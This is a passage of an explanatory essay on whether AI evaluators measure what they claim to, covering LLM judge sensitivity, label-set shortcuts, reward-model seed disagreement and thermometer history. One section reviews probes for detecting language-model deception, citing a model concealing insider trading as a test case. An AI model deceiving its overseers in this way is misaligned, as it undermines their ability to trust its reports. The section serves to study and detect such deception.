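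The answers averaged only 54 words, so the result may not extend to full essays. Most of the edits test whether the score resists changes that add nothing of value, but a scorer must also respond to real changes in quality. Off-topic answers did receive much lower scores, but going off topic is about the largest change an answer can undergo.

### Does the verdict move when it should?

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, separate these two requirements. Invariance, *S*, is the probability that a judge's verdict stays the same after an edit that leaves the construct unchanged. Sensitivity, *R*, is the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that changes the construct. If *J*(*x*) is the verdict on an item *x*, and *Tx* is the edited item, then

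*S* = P(*J*(*x*) = *J*(*Tx*)) for edits that preserve the construct

*R* = P(*J*(*x*) ≠ *J*(*Tx*)) for edits that change it.

Both must be close to 1 for a judge to be valid. The construct determines which edits belong in which group. For example, making a text more formal should affect a verdict on its tone but not on its accuracy.

A judge that gives every item the same verdict has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0. It would pass any test of whether formatting, word order or length affects it. A judge that changes its verdict after any edit has *S* = 0 and *R* = 1. The average of *S* and *R* is 0.5 for both, so it can't distinguish these two useless judges. Every other combination is also possible, because a judge's response to one group of edits doesn't determine its response to the other. Studies showing that judges ignore irrelevant changes therefore put no lower limit on *R*, no matter how many there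 are.

However, the same judge can have a high *S* and a low *R*, or the reverse, depending on how much its assessment must shift before its verdict changes. Requiring a larger shift raises *S* and lowers *R*. Chen and colleagues therefore asked each judge for a graded score, applied their own threshold, and compared the judges at settings where *S* was at least 0.90.

Their construct was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. For example, a claim might say that a method "may improve performance in this basin". A scope edit makes the claim cover more cases, such as by changing "this basin" to "all basins". A strength edit makes the claim more certain about the same cases, such as by deleting "may". The team used four kinds of scope edit, three kinds of strength edit, and five other kinds that were meant to preserve the claim's meaning, such as changes to format, formality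 or clause order.

One family of language models wrote the edits, another checked them for unintended changes, and a third supplied the judges. People decided which edits changed the claim, so the experiment did not test the judges against another model's opinion. Three annotators independently labelled all 478 sentence pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited or what kind of edit it contained. They agreed on 85% of comparisons, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.78. The team kept an edit only if most annotators saw the intended effect, which left 116 scope edits, 130 strength edits and 96 edits that preserved the claim.

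The annotators also rejected two of the five kinds of edit that were meant to be harmless. One was padding, which often added phrases such as "as is well known" that assert something new. The other added descriptive detail, and one annotator thought that describing a thing more precisely changes what a sentence claims about it. These were the two kinds that added length, so the reported values of *S* do not show whether added length affects the judges.

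| Judge | *S* | *R* | *R*, scope edits | *R*, strength edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
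| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the edits that should not have affected it, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have. Even the best judge missed 44% of the edits that mattered. Nemotron and DeepSeek were equally good at ignoring irrelevant edits, but Nemotron detected nearly twice as many relevant ones, so a developer who tested only irrelevant edits would have rated the two judges as equal.

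Repeatability was no better as a guide. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive judge, was also the least consistent when regrading the same sentence, with an agreement of 0.41 compared with 0.68 to 1.00 for the others. Random variation could explain only a small part of its sensitivity, because its verdict changed on just 8.3% of the harmless edits.

All seven judges detected scope edits more often than strength edits, although the difference was negligible for Llama 4 Scout. The average gap was 0.121, with a bootstrap interval of 0.052 to 0.189. Human annotators agreed about equally often on the two kinds (90% and 89% of comparisons), so ambiguous edits probably don't explain the gap. Deleted hedges, such as a dropped "may", were the hardest to detect, at 21%, so a journal that used an average judge from this group to catch overclaiming would miss about four in five of them.

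The division of edits into scope and strength is less well supported than the finding that the judges' overall sensitivity is low. The judges detected the removal of a condition, which counts as a strength edit, more often than two of the four kinds of scope edit. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that another grouping of the edits explains the results at least as well, accounting for 50% of the variation between kinds of edit, compared with 40% for theirs.

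Some of the low sensitivity may also come from the task. The annotators saw both sentences together, whereas the judges graded each one, and a coarse grade can hide a difference that a direct comparison would reveal. The judges were all small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones might do better. The experiment also covers only one construct, in which changing two words can matter, and a judge that fails to detect a deleted "may" could still detect a wrong answer in arithmetic.

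### How much of a label set can surface features predict?

If judges miss so many real changes, their high agreement with human labels needs explaining. Chen and colleagues suggest that many label sets are too easy to match. They define a label set's validation power as

validation power = human ceiling − surface-only agreement.

The human ceiling is people's agreement with the labels. Surface-only agreement is the best agreement achieved by a few simple predictors that are supposed to have no access to meaning. One uses only length, another uses character patterns, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedging words, and a third is meant to infer how each item was produced. If the best of these does as well as people, validation power is zero, and high agreement with the labels is no evidence that a judge understands anything.

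The team trained such predictors on four public sets of paired answers and tested them on held-out pairs. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Label set | Pairs | Surface-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 3,981 | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 5,926 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% |

The audit reports no human ceiling for these sets, so it gives only one of the two numbers needed to calculate each set's validation power. For MT-Bench, the ceiling can be estimated from the original 2023 study, in which two human voters agreed on 81% of untied comparisons. If the two answers are equally common, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus 1, which gives 0.62 for the voters and 0.35 for the surface-only predictor. Validation power is then about 0.27. This estimate is rough because the two studies did not necessarily use the same pairs,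 but it suggests that MT-Bench is still quite useful for validation. GPT-4 agreed with the voters 85% of the time, well above any result from the surface-only predictor.

Smaller margins over chance can be misleading. A judge that agreed with 70% of the votes would be 20 percentage points above chance, but only 2.6 points above the 67.4% reached by a program that did not understand either answer.

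RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, shows how hard the problem is to remove. Because reward models often favour long answers, RewardBench constrained the chosen answers to be no longer than the rejected ones. In the released data, the chosen answer is still longer in 40.3% of pairs. A reward model that always preferred the shorter answer would be right on the other 59.7%, which is above chance, so the control reversed the advantage of length without eliminating it. RM-Bench does better because it presents each answer in three styles and compares every combination, so style can't reliably identify the right answer.

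The most extreme result came from a dataset that two members of the team had helped build. Its labels recorded which of two production processes had generated each text, and surface features predicted 99.6% of them. A judge can match such labels by recognising the process, so they can be useless for validation even when they are correct.

Some of the audit's conclusions are too strong. Chen and colleagues say the problem looks mild when a predictor is given one answer at a time and serious when it is given pairs, but they compare chance-corrected figures for single answers with raw accuracy for pairs. On the chance-corrected scale, showing pairs raised the result for MT-Bench only from 0.30 to 0.35 and lowered it for RM-Bench from 0.22 to 0.10. A predictor that uses character patterns may also capture some content, since words are character patterns too.

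Labels that can be predicted from surface cues also don't show that a judge uses those cues. The surface-only predictors learned from other pairs in the same dataset. A reward model trained on that dataset could do the same, but a prompted LLM judge has no such training. The team could test only two of the 20 possible transfers of a predictor from one dataset to another, because most of the datasets use different labels. Kappa fell to 0.16 in one transfer and 0.11 in the other, which suggests that the useful cues are largely specific to each dataset.

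The MT-Bench voters may have preferred longer or better-formatted answers, in which case a judge of human preference should favour them too. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the voters did, and nobody could from the votes alone. Finding out would require an editing experiment like the one for the helpfulness judge, with people voting again on the edited answers.

### Probes for truth and deception

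Instead of relying on a language model's outputs, some researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing text. They often want to find out what the model represents as true even when its output differs. They typically train the probe on simple sentences labelled true or false and report its accuracy on held-out sentences.

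Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed that accuracy on labelled statements is weak evidence that a probe tracks truth. They tested a published probing method on negated statements, after it had performed well on plain statements about subjects such as cities and companies. The probes largely failed to generalise. Adding "not" to a sentence changes little of its wording but reverses its truth, so the negated statements tested whether the probes were sensitive to truth. A probe could pass the original test by responding to whether "Paris" and "France" usually go together. It would then classify "Paris is in France" correctly and "Paris is not in France" incorrectly.

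Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that better accuracy would not establish that a probe detects truth. In a list of simple factual claims, the true sentences differ from the false ones in many other ways, such as being widely believed and resembling sentences in the model's training data. A probe may be detecting any of these properties instead, which is the human simulator problem applied to the network's internal states.

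The labels also differ slightly from the construct. They record whether a sentence is true, while the probe is meant to measure whether the model believes it. If the model is mistaken about 5% of the sentences, a perfect probe for its beliefs would match only 95% of the labels, and a probe that matched all of them would have to be measuring something other than the model's beliefs.

The failure on negation was partly fixable. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) traced it to a component of the activations that separates true from false in opposite directions for plain and negated statements. They then built a classifier that accounts for this component and reaches 94% accuracy. The improvement came from studying a systematic error that a larger sample of plain statements would never have revealed.

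Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest text from Llama 3.3 70B, then tested them on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. This is much stronger evidence than accuracy on more examples like those used in training, because the situations were new. Even so, the researchers judged the probes insufficient as a robust defence. A text about hiding a crime also differs from ordinary chat in subject matter, so few false alarms on chat do not show that the probe can tell a lie from an honest discussion of lying.

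*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tested lie detectors, including probes, on seven datasets containing different kinds of lie. The detectors systematically missed some kinds, especially lies that a reader could not identify from the transcript alone. Reading the activations would be most useful in those cases.

A 2026 study by Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh found the same weakness with a related construct, the strength of the evidence behind a clinical claim. According to Chen and colleagues, probes recovered the graded label from every language model tested, but much of the signal came from word choice, and the signal did not transfer between medical topics.

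## Can equally accurate evaluators measure different things?

A model that responds to an essay's length and a model that responds to its argument can match held-out marks equally well. Training lowers the average error on one set of labels and testing measures it on another, so neither step determines which of the two models a developer gets. That may depend on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set a network's starting weights.

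In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Statisticians had long known that models with nearly the same accuracy can make conflicting predictions. They call this the Rashomon effect, and *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) traces the term through several decades of work.

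One of D'Amour and colleagues' examples is a model of an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D* per day, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts therefore determine only the difference between the two terms. In an invented case where the growth rate is 0.2, the counts fit β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.7 with *D* = 2 equally well. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, compared with about 4.5% with the second. Information about how long patients stay infectious would help distinguish the two pairs, while more careful counting in those weeks would not.

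Any accurate model trained on the pneumonia records would have learned the error about asthma. When a training procedure is underspecified, however, some of the models it could return may not make such an error. Retraining with another random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, can then change how the model behaves.

D'Amour and colleagues tested this on learned evaluators that score how similar two sentences are in meaning. They trained the language model BERT from scratch five times with different random seeds, then trained 20 separate evaluators from each copy on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The evaluators all matched held-out human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90.

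The researchers then had each evaluator compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. If an evaluator did not associate a profession with either gender, the two scores would be equal on average. For each evaluator, the researchers measured how closely the difference between the scores tracked the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and accuracy barely predicted them (rank correlation 0.21). A correlation does not show how large the score differences were, so an evaluator at 0.7 did not necessarily make bigger errors than one at 0.3. But a developer who saw only the held-out ratings would have had no reason to choose one over the other.

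Changing the instrument can expose similar differences. The same team trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs, varying only the seed in the last stage of training, and tested them on a type of camera that was not in the training data. The models' performance varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. Two of them gave similarly well-calibrated probabilities on four familiar cameras but clearly different ones on the fifth. Some extra variation was likely because the new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test. After allowing for this, the difference in variation was still larger than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.007).

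### Reward models that differ by a random seed

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment on reward models. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, using a new seed each time, then trained each copy five times on the same preference data. This produced 25 reward models for each size and task. At the largest size, the models matched an average of 71.4% of held-out preferences between summaries and 69.2% of those between chat answers. The standard deviations were only 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points.

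The researchers then gave pairs of these models the same candidate outputs and recorded how often both chose the same one as best. The table shows the results for the largest models.

| Task | Candidates | Expected by chance | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 2 | 50% | 85.9% | 78.1% |
| Summaries | 16 | 6.3% | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Chat answers | 2 | 50% | 86.0% | 81.2% |
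| Chat answers | 16 | 6.3% | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Two reward models with different pretraining seeds usually chose different winners from 16 candidates. This disagreement may be minor, because several of the 16 could be almost equally good. A better guide is how highly other models scored the winner. When a reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, it gave the winners an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Models with the same pretraining seed gave the winners an average of 2.63, and models with other pretraining seeds gave them 2.35. About three quarters of the apparent improvement therefore remained when models with other seeds scored the winners.

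Any noisy score produces some shortfall, because the highest score often goes to an answer that the model happens to overrate. But models with the same pretraining seed confirmed more of the improvement, about 89%. These models share some errors that must come from pretraining, before they saw any preference labels.

Raw scores can exaggerate these disagreements, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models under identical conditions and compared their scores on a scale from 1 to 20. On reasoning questions, the variance between models in the accepted response's score averaged 4.71 (a standard deviation of about 2 points), but the variance in the gap between the accepted and rejected responses averaged only 0.09. Nearly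 all of the disagreement on these questions therefore came from models scoring both responses higher or lower by a similar amount, which doesn't affect how they rank the two.

On chat questions, the two variances were 4.22 and 2.37, so much more of the disagreement remained. One model could score the accepted response 3 points above the rejected one and another could score it 6 points above, yet both would rank it first. Banerjee and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in interpreting the remaining disagreement as disagreement about preferences.

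Accuracy on preference pairs also doesn't settle how a reward model should score several good answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to name a 2019 Wimbledon winner. Any winner is a correct answer, but a reward model may score one above another. The best reward models agree with 94% of the labels on RewardBench and 84% on its successor, RewardBench 2, but the paper argues that these figures don't reveal such arbitrary differences. If each label records only that a good answer beat a bad one, a model can match every label and still rank the good answers in any order.

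Evidence from repeated training runs fits this explanation. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 varied by about 0.011 overall across five seeds, but by 0.072 on Ties, a part of the benchmark whose questions have several acceptable answers. Repeating the training with one fixed seed reduced the variation on Ties to 0.008, so differences between computers could not have caused much of the variation across seeds.

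The choice of base model, the language model that a developer turns into a reward model, has a more predictable effect than the seed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. Models based on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those based on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love". The pattern reversed when the researchers asked for the worst thing.

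Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both bases on identical preferences to rule out differences in training data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. With about 100,000 pairs it mostly disappeared, but reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. These tests scored single words, which is unusual, and a bias in single words might matter little in a long answer. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a related effect in full responses. Reward models slightly favoured text written by their own base model, even after the researchers separated the models by training data.

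### From prediction to measurement

A developer who only wants to predict preferences may not mind which of 25 equally accurate reward models they get. Žliobaitė considers the case where people treat a model's output as a measurement. If two equally accurate models differ systematically in their outputs, the measurement depends on which model someone happened to train.

Žliobaitė calls a model used in this way a learned measurement function. It takes an input *x* and a context *c* and returns a number, which people interpret as a measurement of some quantity *z*. For air temperature, the input might be sensor readings and the contexts might include summer and winter. The quantity *z* must mean the same thing in every context. Switching from air temperature to road surface temperature would change the quantity being measured.

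The definition of stability compares admissible realisations, which are versions of a measurement procedure that are all meant to measure *z*. Two training runs with different seeds would normally count, as would a model retrained on new data or one that uses other sensors. Each version must follow the stated training procedure and may differ only in ways that ordinary validation does not determine.

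Let *M* be the set of measurement functions that these versions produce. The measurement of *z* is stable if, for every pair *m*₁ and *m*₂ in *M*, every observation *o* and every context *c*,

*m*₁(φ₁(*o*), *c*) ≈ *m*₂(φ₂(*o*), *c*).

Here *o* is the situation being measured, such as the air in a street at noon, and φ₁ and φ₂ turn it into each model's inputs. The sign ≈ means the two results agree after a permitted change of scale. For example, a model that reports 20 °C agrees with one that reports 68 °F. Likewise, two reward models agree if their scores for each prompt differ only by a constant, as they nearly did on Banerjee and colleagues' reasoning questions.

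The definition requires the models' outputs to agree, but the models can reach them in different ways, just as mercury and electronic thermometers can both measure temperature. Learned models can give the same answer on different grounds, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls decision-basis multiplicity. Two essay scorers might give an essay the same mark, one based on its vocabulary and the other on its length. They would pass Žliobaitė's test until a long essay in simple words made their marks differ, which is why the definition covers every observation.

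Žliobaitė argues that three standard checks cannot establish stability, because each of them examines one model at a time.

- Generalisation means that a model's average error stays low on new data. Many different models can have the same average error.
- Calibration means that a model's stated uncertainty matches how often it is wrong. Two models can both describe their uncertainty correctly and be wrong in opposite directions.
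- Robustness means that a model's predictions change little when someone disturbs its inputs. A second model can be equally steady around a different value.

Two thermometers can pass all three tests and still disagree. In an invented example, Thermometer A reads 1 degree too high on humid days and 1 degree too low on dry days, while Thermometer B does the reverse. If their errors are the same next year, both generalise equally well. They can also both correctly report a typical error of 1 degree and be insensitive to small disturbances. Yet A reads 2 degrees higher than B on humid days and 2 degrees lower on dry days.

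### Two models of the temperature in an Italian street

To show that this can happen with real data, Žliobaitė trained two models to infer air temperature from other sensors. The device that collected the data had five metal-oxide gas sensors and stood beside a polluted road in an Italian city from March 2004 to February 2005 (UCI Machine Learning Repository, *Air Quality*, 2016). The 9,358 hourly records also include temperature and humidity. The gas sensors drifted over the year and responded to gases other than their targets, so they are a realistic example of imperfect inputs.

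Both models were linear regressions, which add up their inputs with fixed weights, and both used relative and absolute humidity. Model A also used the sensors for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, while Model B used those for hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide. Žliobaitė chose the two sets of inputs so that each would predict temperature well from partly different information. She trained the models on the first 60% of the records, skipped the next 20%, and tested them on the last 20%.

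The two models had similar squared errors in both the training and test periods. Their prediction intervals covered the true temperature about as often as they should have, and adding random noise to the inputs increased both models' errors similarly. By the usual standards, a developer could have used either one. But when Žliobaitė subtracted Model B's predictions from Model A's and plotted the difference against the true temperature, its size and direction changed with the temperature, whereas random errors would have scattered evenly around zero.

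Žliobaitė concludes that the procedure does not provide a stable measurement of temperature. Žliobaitė applies a principle from physical measurement, that instruments measuring the same quantity should agree apart from calibration and noise.

The test may not represent all seasons, because Žliobaitė's code discards every hour with a missing value in any column, including columns that neither model uses. This removes much of the data, since four columns of reference gas measurements have so many gaps that *Double-Coupling Learning for Multi-Task Data Stream Classification* (2019) left them out when using the same dataset.

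### How much can two accurate models disagree?

Two short derivations, neither of which is in Žliobaitė's paper, help to show what the disagreement means. The first limits its size. Let *y* be the true value, and let *f* and *g* be two models' predictions. The gap between the predictions is the difference between their errors:

*f* − *g* = (*f* − *y*) − (*g* − *y*).

The root-mean-square (RMS) of a set of numbers is the square root of their average square, and it obeys the triangle inequality. On the same data, therefore,

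RMS(*f* − *g*) ≤ RMS(*f* − *y*) + RMS(*g* − *y*).

If one model has an RMS error of 1 degree and the other 1.5 degrees, the RMS gap between them cannot exceed 2.5 degrees, the sum of their errors. It would be about 1.8 degrees if their errors were unrelated. The invented thermometers reach their limit, since each has an error of 1 degree and they always differ by 2.

Stability therefore depends partly on accuracy, although Žliobaitė describes the two as varying independently. If both models are very accurate on a set of data, they must nearly agree on average. They can still disagree badly in rare cases, because a 5-degree gap in 1% of hours adds only half a degree to the RMS gap. But a large typical gap can appear only on data where at least one model has a large error. The developer would usually have to look for such data in a new setting, as D'Amour and colleagues did with a new camera.

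Two models that predict the labels almost perfectly will also agree closely with each other, but the labels may miss part of the construct. For example, both models could predict medical bills almost perfectly and still misjudge how ill the patients are. Models that agree less closely with the labels can differ much more from each other, as did the two invented judges that both correlated 0.80 with the same ratings.

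The second derivation concerns the pattern in the disagreement. A least-squares regression with a constant term chooses its weights so that, on the data used to fit it, the errors *y* − *f* are uncorrelated with the predictions *f*. The covariance of *f* and *y* therefore equals the variance of *f*. *R*², the share of the variance in *y* that the model explains, equals Var(*f*)/Var(*y*). The slope of the line that relates the predictions to the true values is then

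slope = Cov(*f*, *y*)/Var(*y*) = Var(*f*)/Var(*y*) = *R*².

If *R*² is 0.90, the predictions rise on average by only 0.90 degrees for each degree of true temperature. With an *R*² of 0.80, they rise by 0.80 degrees. The difference between two such models therefore grows by 0.1 degree per degree, even if they both respond to temperature in the same way and one is simply noisier. For a mean temperature of 15 °C, the straight-line averages look like this:

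| True temperature | Prediction, *R*² = 0.90 | Prediction, *R*² = 0.80 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 6 °C | 7 °C | −1 °C |
| 15 °C | 15 °C | 15 °C | 0 °C |
| 25 °C | 24 °C | 23 °C | +1 °C |

A plot of this difference against the true temperature would show that the disagreement varies with temperature. This pattern comes from shrinkage, the tendency of uncertain predictions to stay close to the average. A developer could remove it by stretching the predictions away from the mean, but this would increase the average squared error, from 20% to 25% of the variance in temperature for the model with an *R*² of 0.80. Someone who selects models by squared error will therefore prefer the shrunken predictions.

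Shrinkage can still bias comparisons that rely on a model's predictions. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) describes this problem in models that estimate poverty from satellite images. If researchers use such estimates to compare places that received aid with places that did not, they will underestimate the difference, even if the model has a high *R*² on new data.

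Shrinkage probably explains only part of Žliobaitė's plot. A model with an *R*² of 0.80 has twice the squared error of one with 0.90, so few people would call their accuracy comparable. Values of 0.90 and 0.88 would produce a slope of only 0.02. The identity is also exact only on the fitting data, and the plot covers a later period, when sensor drift could have changed both models' slopes. Žliobaitė does not report *R*² for either model. A fairer test would estimate each model's shrinkage, correct for it, and check how much of the pattern remained.

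The disagreement in this case looks more like a limitation of linear models than a sign that the sensors leave the temperature ambiguous. Both models received absolute humidity, which is the amount of water vapour in the air, and relative humidity, which compares that amount with the most the air could hold. Dividing absolute humidity by relative humidity gives that maximum, which depends almost entirely on temperature, so the two readings are nearly enough to calculate the temperature exactly. A linear regression can't divide one input by another, so each model had to approximate the relationship with the help of its gas sensors. Two models that used the right formula would both have very small errors, so by the limit above they would have to agree.

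### Who decides which models should agree?

A more basic objection to the case study is that Žliobaitė had the true temperature for every hour and so did not have to treat the two models as equals. A developer could plot each model's error against the temperature, see which model was more accurate on cold days, and choose or recalibrate accordingly. Žliobaitė's framework does not allow this step. Under it, when two admissible models disagree, neither can be declared the valid one, because the measurement itself is not well defined.

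That conclusion is hard to accept for temperature, which a conventional thermometer measures well. Žliobaitė accepts that temperature is well defined and places the ambiguity in the mechanism that training selects. This can fairly be read as a claim that the training procedure is an unreliable way to make thermometers, even if it produces a good one. The argument is stronger where no reference exists. If two reward models match the preference labels equally well but disagree about which answer is more helpful, the developer has no independent measure of helpfulness to check them against.

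Comparing models is also useful before any reference readings are available. On a hydroelectric generator without rotor sensors, developers could retrain the temperature model several times and see whether the versions disagreed. Large disagreement would suggest that at least some versions were wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right, since they could all share a mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors that every reward model in a group made, and LLM judges can share errors too.

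Developers can also use disagreements between evaluators to decide which new labels to pay for. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) compares ten reward models on cases selected because the models disagree, and uses some of those cases to improve the models. A label can distinguish two models only if they chose different winners, in which case it always counts against at least one of them.

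The harder objection is that the verdict depends on which realisations someone decides to admit. In the Italian case, refitting Model A to the same data would give the same weights, because least squares has a single solution unless some inputs are redundant. If only models with Model A's sensors and training data were admissible, the measurement would be perfectly stable. It becomes unstable when Žliobaitė admits Model B. A critic could argue that the two models are different instruments, that one might be worse, and that its faults need not discredit the other.

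Žliobaitė replies that different instruments, sensor configurations and preprocessing methods are routinely used to measure the same quantity, and asks developers to state which variations they expect not to change the measurement. This is reasonable, because a company that plans to replace its reward model every few months and compare new scores with old ones is assuming that the models are interchangeable. It should test that assumption with different seeds and base models. Using one fixed model for a single comparison requires much weaker assumptions.

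But the framework gives no rule for drawing the boundary, and a developer could make almost any procedure look stable by drawing it narrowly. It also sets no threshold for how close "≈" must be, and Žliobaitė leaves statistical guarantees to future work. Stability can't be the only goal, because a family of models that always predicts 15 °C would be perfectly stable. Žliobaitė accepts that measurements must also be accurate and recommends giving up a modest amount of accuracy for greater stability when several models perform about equally well.

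Žliobaitė also concedes that models that fail the test may still predict, rank or support decisions very well. Their outputs should then be called predictive proxies. Any of the 25 large reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained on summaries would correctly predict about 71% of similar human preferences, so a company that wants only those predictions can use any of them. If it wants to publish the highest-scoring of 16 summaries as the best one, it should first check whether a model with a different seed would have picked the same summary.

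## Why is systematic disagreement taken as a sign of failure?

The expectation that instruments for the same quantity should agree comes from physical measurement. Thermometers are a good test of it because scientists had to choose between them before there was an accepted temperature scale to check them against. An eighteenth-century experimenter could fill a glass tube with a liquid, mark its level in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, and divide the distance between the marks into equal degrees. Thermometers made this way agree at the two marks whatever the liquid, but thermometers with different liquids can disagree in between. The philosopher Hasok Chang wrote a book about this problem in 2004, and NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, gives these readings.

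| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Reading the thermometers more carefully would not close these gaps, because the liquids expand at different rates, and those rates change as the liquids warm. The choice of liquid can even change which of two dishes appears to have warmed more. If one dish warms from 0 to 50 degrees on the mercury thermometer and another warms from 50 to 75, the first has warmed twice as much. On the water thermometer, the first has warmed by 26 degrees and the second by 31.

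### Why theory could not choose a thermometer

An experimenter cannot find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature without already knowing the temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. Scientists want to measure a quantity *X* but can observe only another quantity *Y*, such as the height of a liquid. They need a law *X* = *f*(*Y*) to infer *X* from *Y*, but they cannot test the law without independent values of *X*.

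Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, tried to calculate those values. He mixed known amounts of hot and ice-cold water and worked out what temperature the mixture should reach. On his scale water boiled at 80 degrees, so equal amounts of boiling and freezing water should have come to 40. At a calculated 40 degrees, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol thermometer 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2. De Luc concluded in 1772 that mercury was the best liquid.

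De Luc's calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms. John Dalton rejected this assumption in 1808 and argued that the mixtures were really hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy, who held a different theory of heat, had argued in 1803 that they were cooler. Pierre-Simon Laplace later used a theory of this kind to derive that air expands in proportion to temperature, but his derivation relied on caloric, a heat fluid that does not exist. Scientists would have needed accurate temperatures to decide between the theories, but they were hoping to get those temperatures from the theories.

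### Regnault asks for less

Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimentalist, set an easier test in the 1840s. If a type of thermometer gives the true temperature, thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. Regnault called this property comparability and tested it by varying details that should have made no difference. He varied the glass in mercury thermometers and compared their readings with those of an air thermometer, which measures temperature by the pressure of enclosed air.

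| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the mercury thermometers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 °C | 150.40 °C | 149.80 °C | 0.60 °C |
| 250 °C | 253.00 °C | 250.05 °C | 2.95 °C |
| 350 °C | 360.50 °C | 354.00 °C | 6.50 °C |

Regnault tested air thermometers by varying the density of the air. When one contained air about 24% less dense than another, their readings never differed by more than 0.29 °C up to about 340 °C. He therefore used, above 100 °C, only air thermometers. The choice of gas still mattered, because a thermometer filled with a gas made from sulphur read up to 2.95 °C lower than one filled with air.

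Regnault used mercury thermometers in his own apparatus to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes, even though he had just discredited them. NYU gives several reasons why this was legitimate, including that the tubes held so little air that an error there would have had little effect. More importantly, Regnault was testing whether the final readings agreed, and he did not need to justify every step that produced them.

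Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes Regnault's result as showing only that air thermometers behaved more consistently than their rivals, not that they were correct. It adds that someone could always have found another detail to vary. At some point Regnault had to judge that the agreement was good enough to continue.

The test also depends on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property cannot have two values in the same situation. Without this principle, 354.00 °C and 360.50 °C could both be the temperature of the same oven at the same time. Chang holds that neither logic nor experience can prove the principle, and concedes that it could be false. People accept it because they can't make sense of a real property that violates it. The possibility that it is false matters little for temperature but more for an attribute such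 as helpfulness, which may not be a single property.

### The argument in steps

Regnault's reasoning applies to any two procedures, and it can be set out as follows.

1. A quantity has one value in a given situation.
2. Someone claims that two procedures both measure this quantity, each to within a stated uncertainty.
3. The results differ by more than those uncertainties allow, and the differences follow a pattern.
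4. The claim is therefore false for at least one of the procedures.

A little algebra shows why nobody needs to know the true value. Let the true value be *z*, and let the two results be *x* = *z* + *e* and *y* = *z* + *f*, where *e* and *f* are the errors. Then

*x* − *y* = *e* − *f*.

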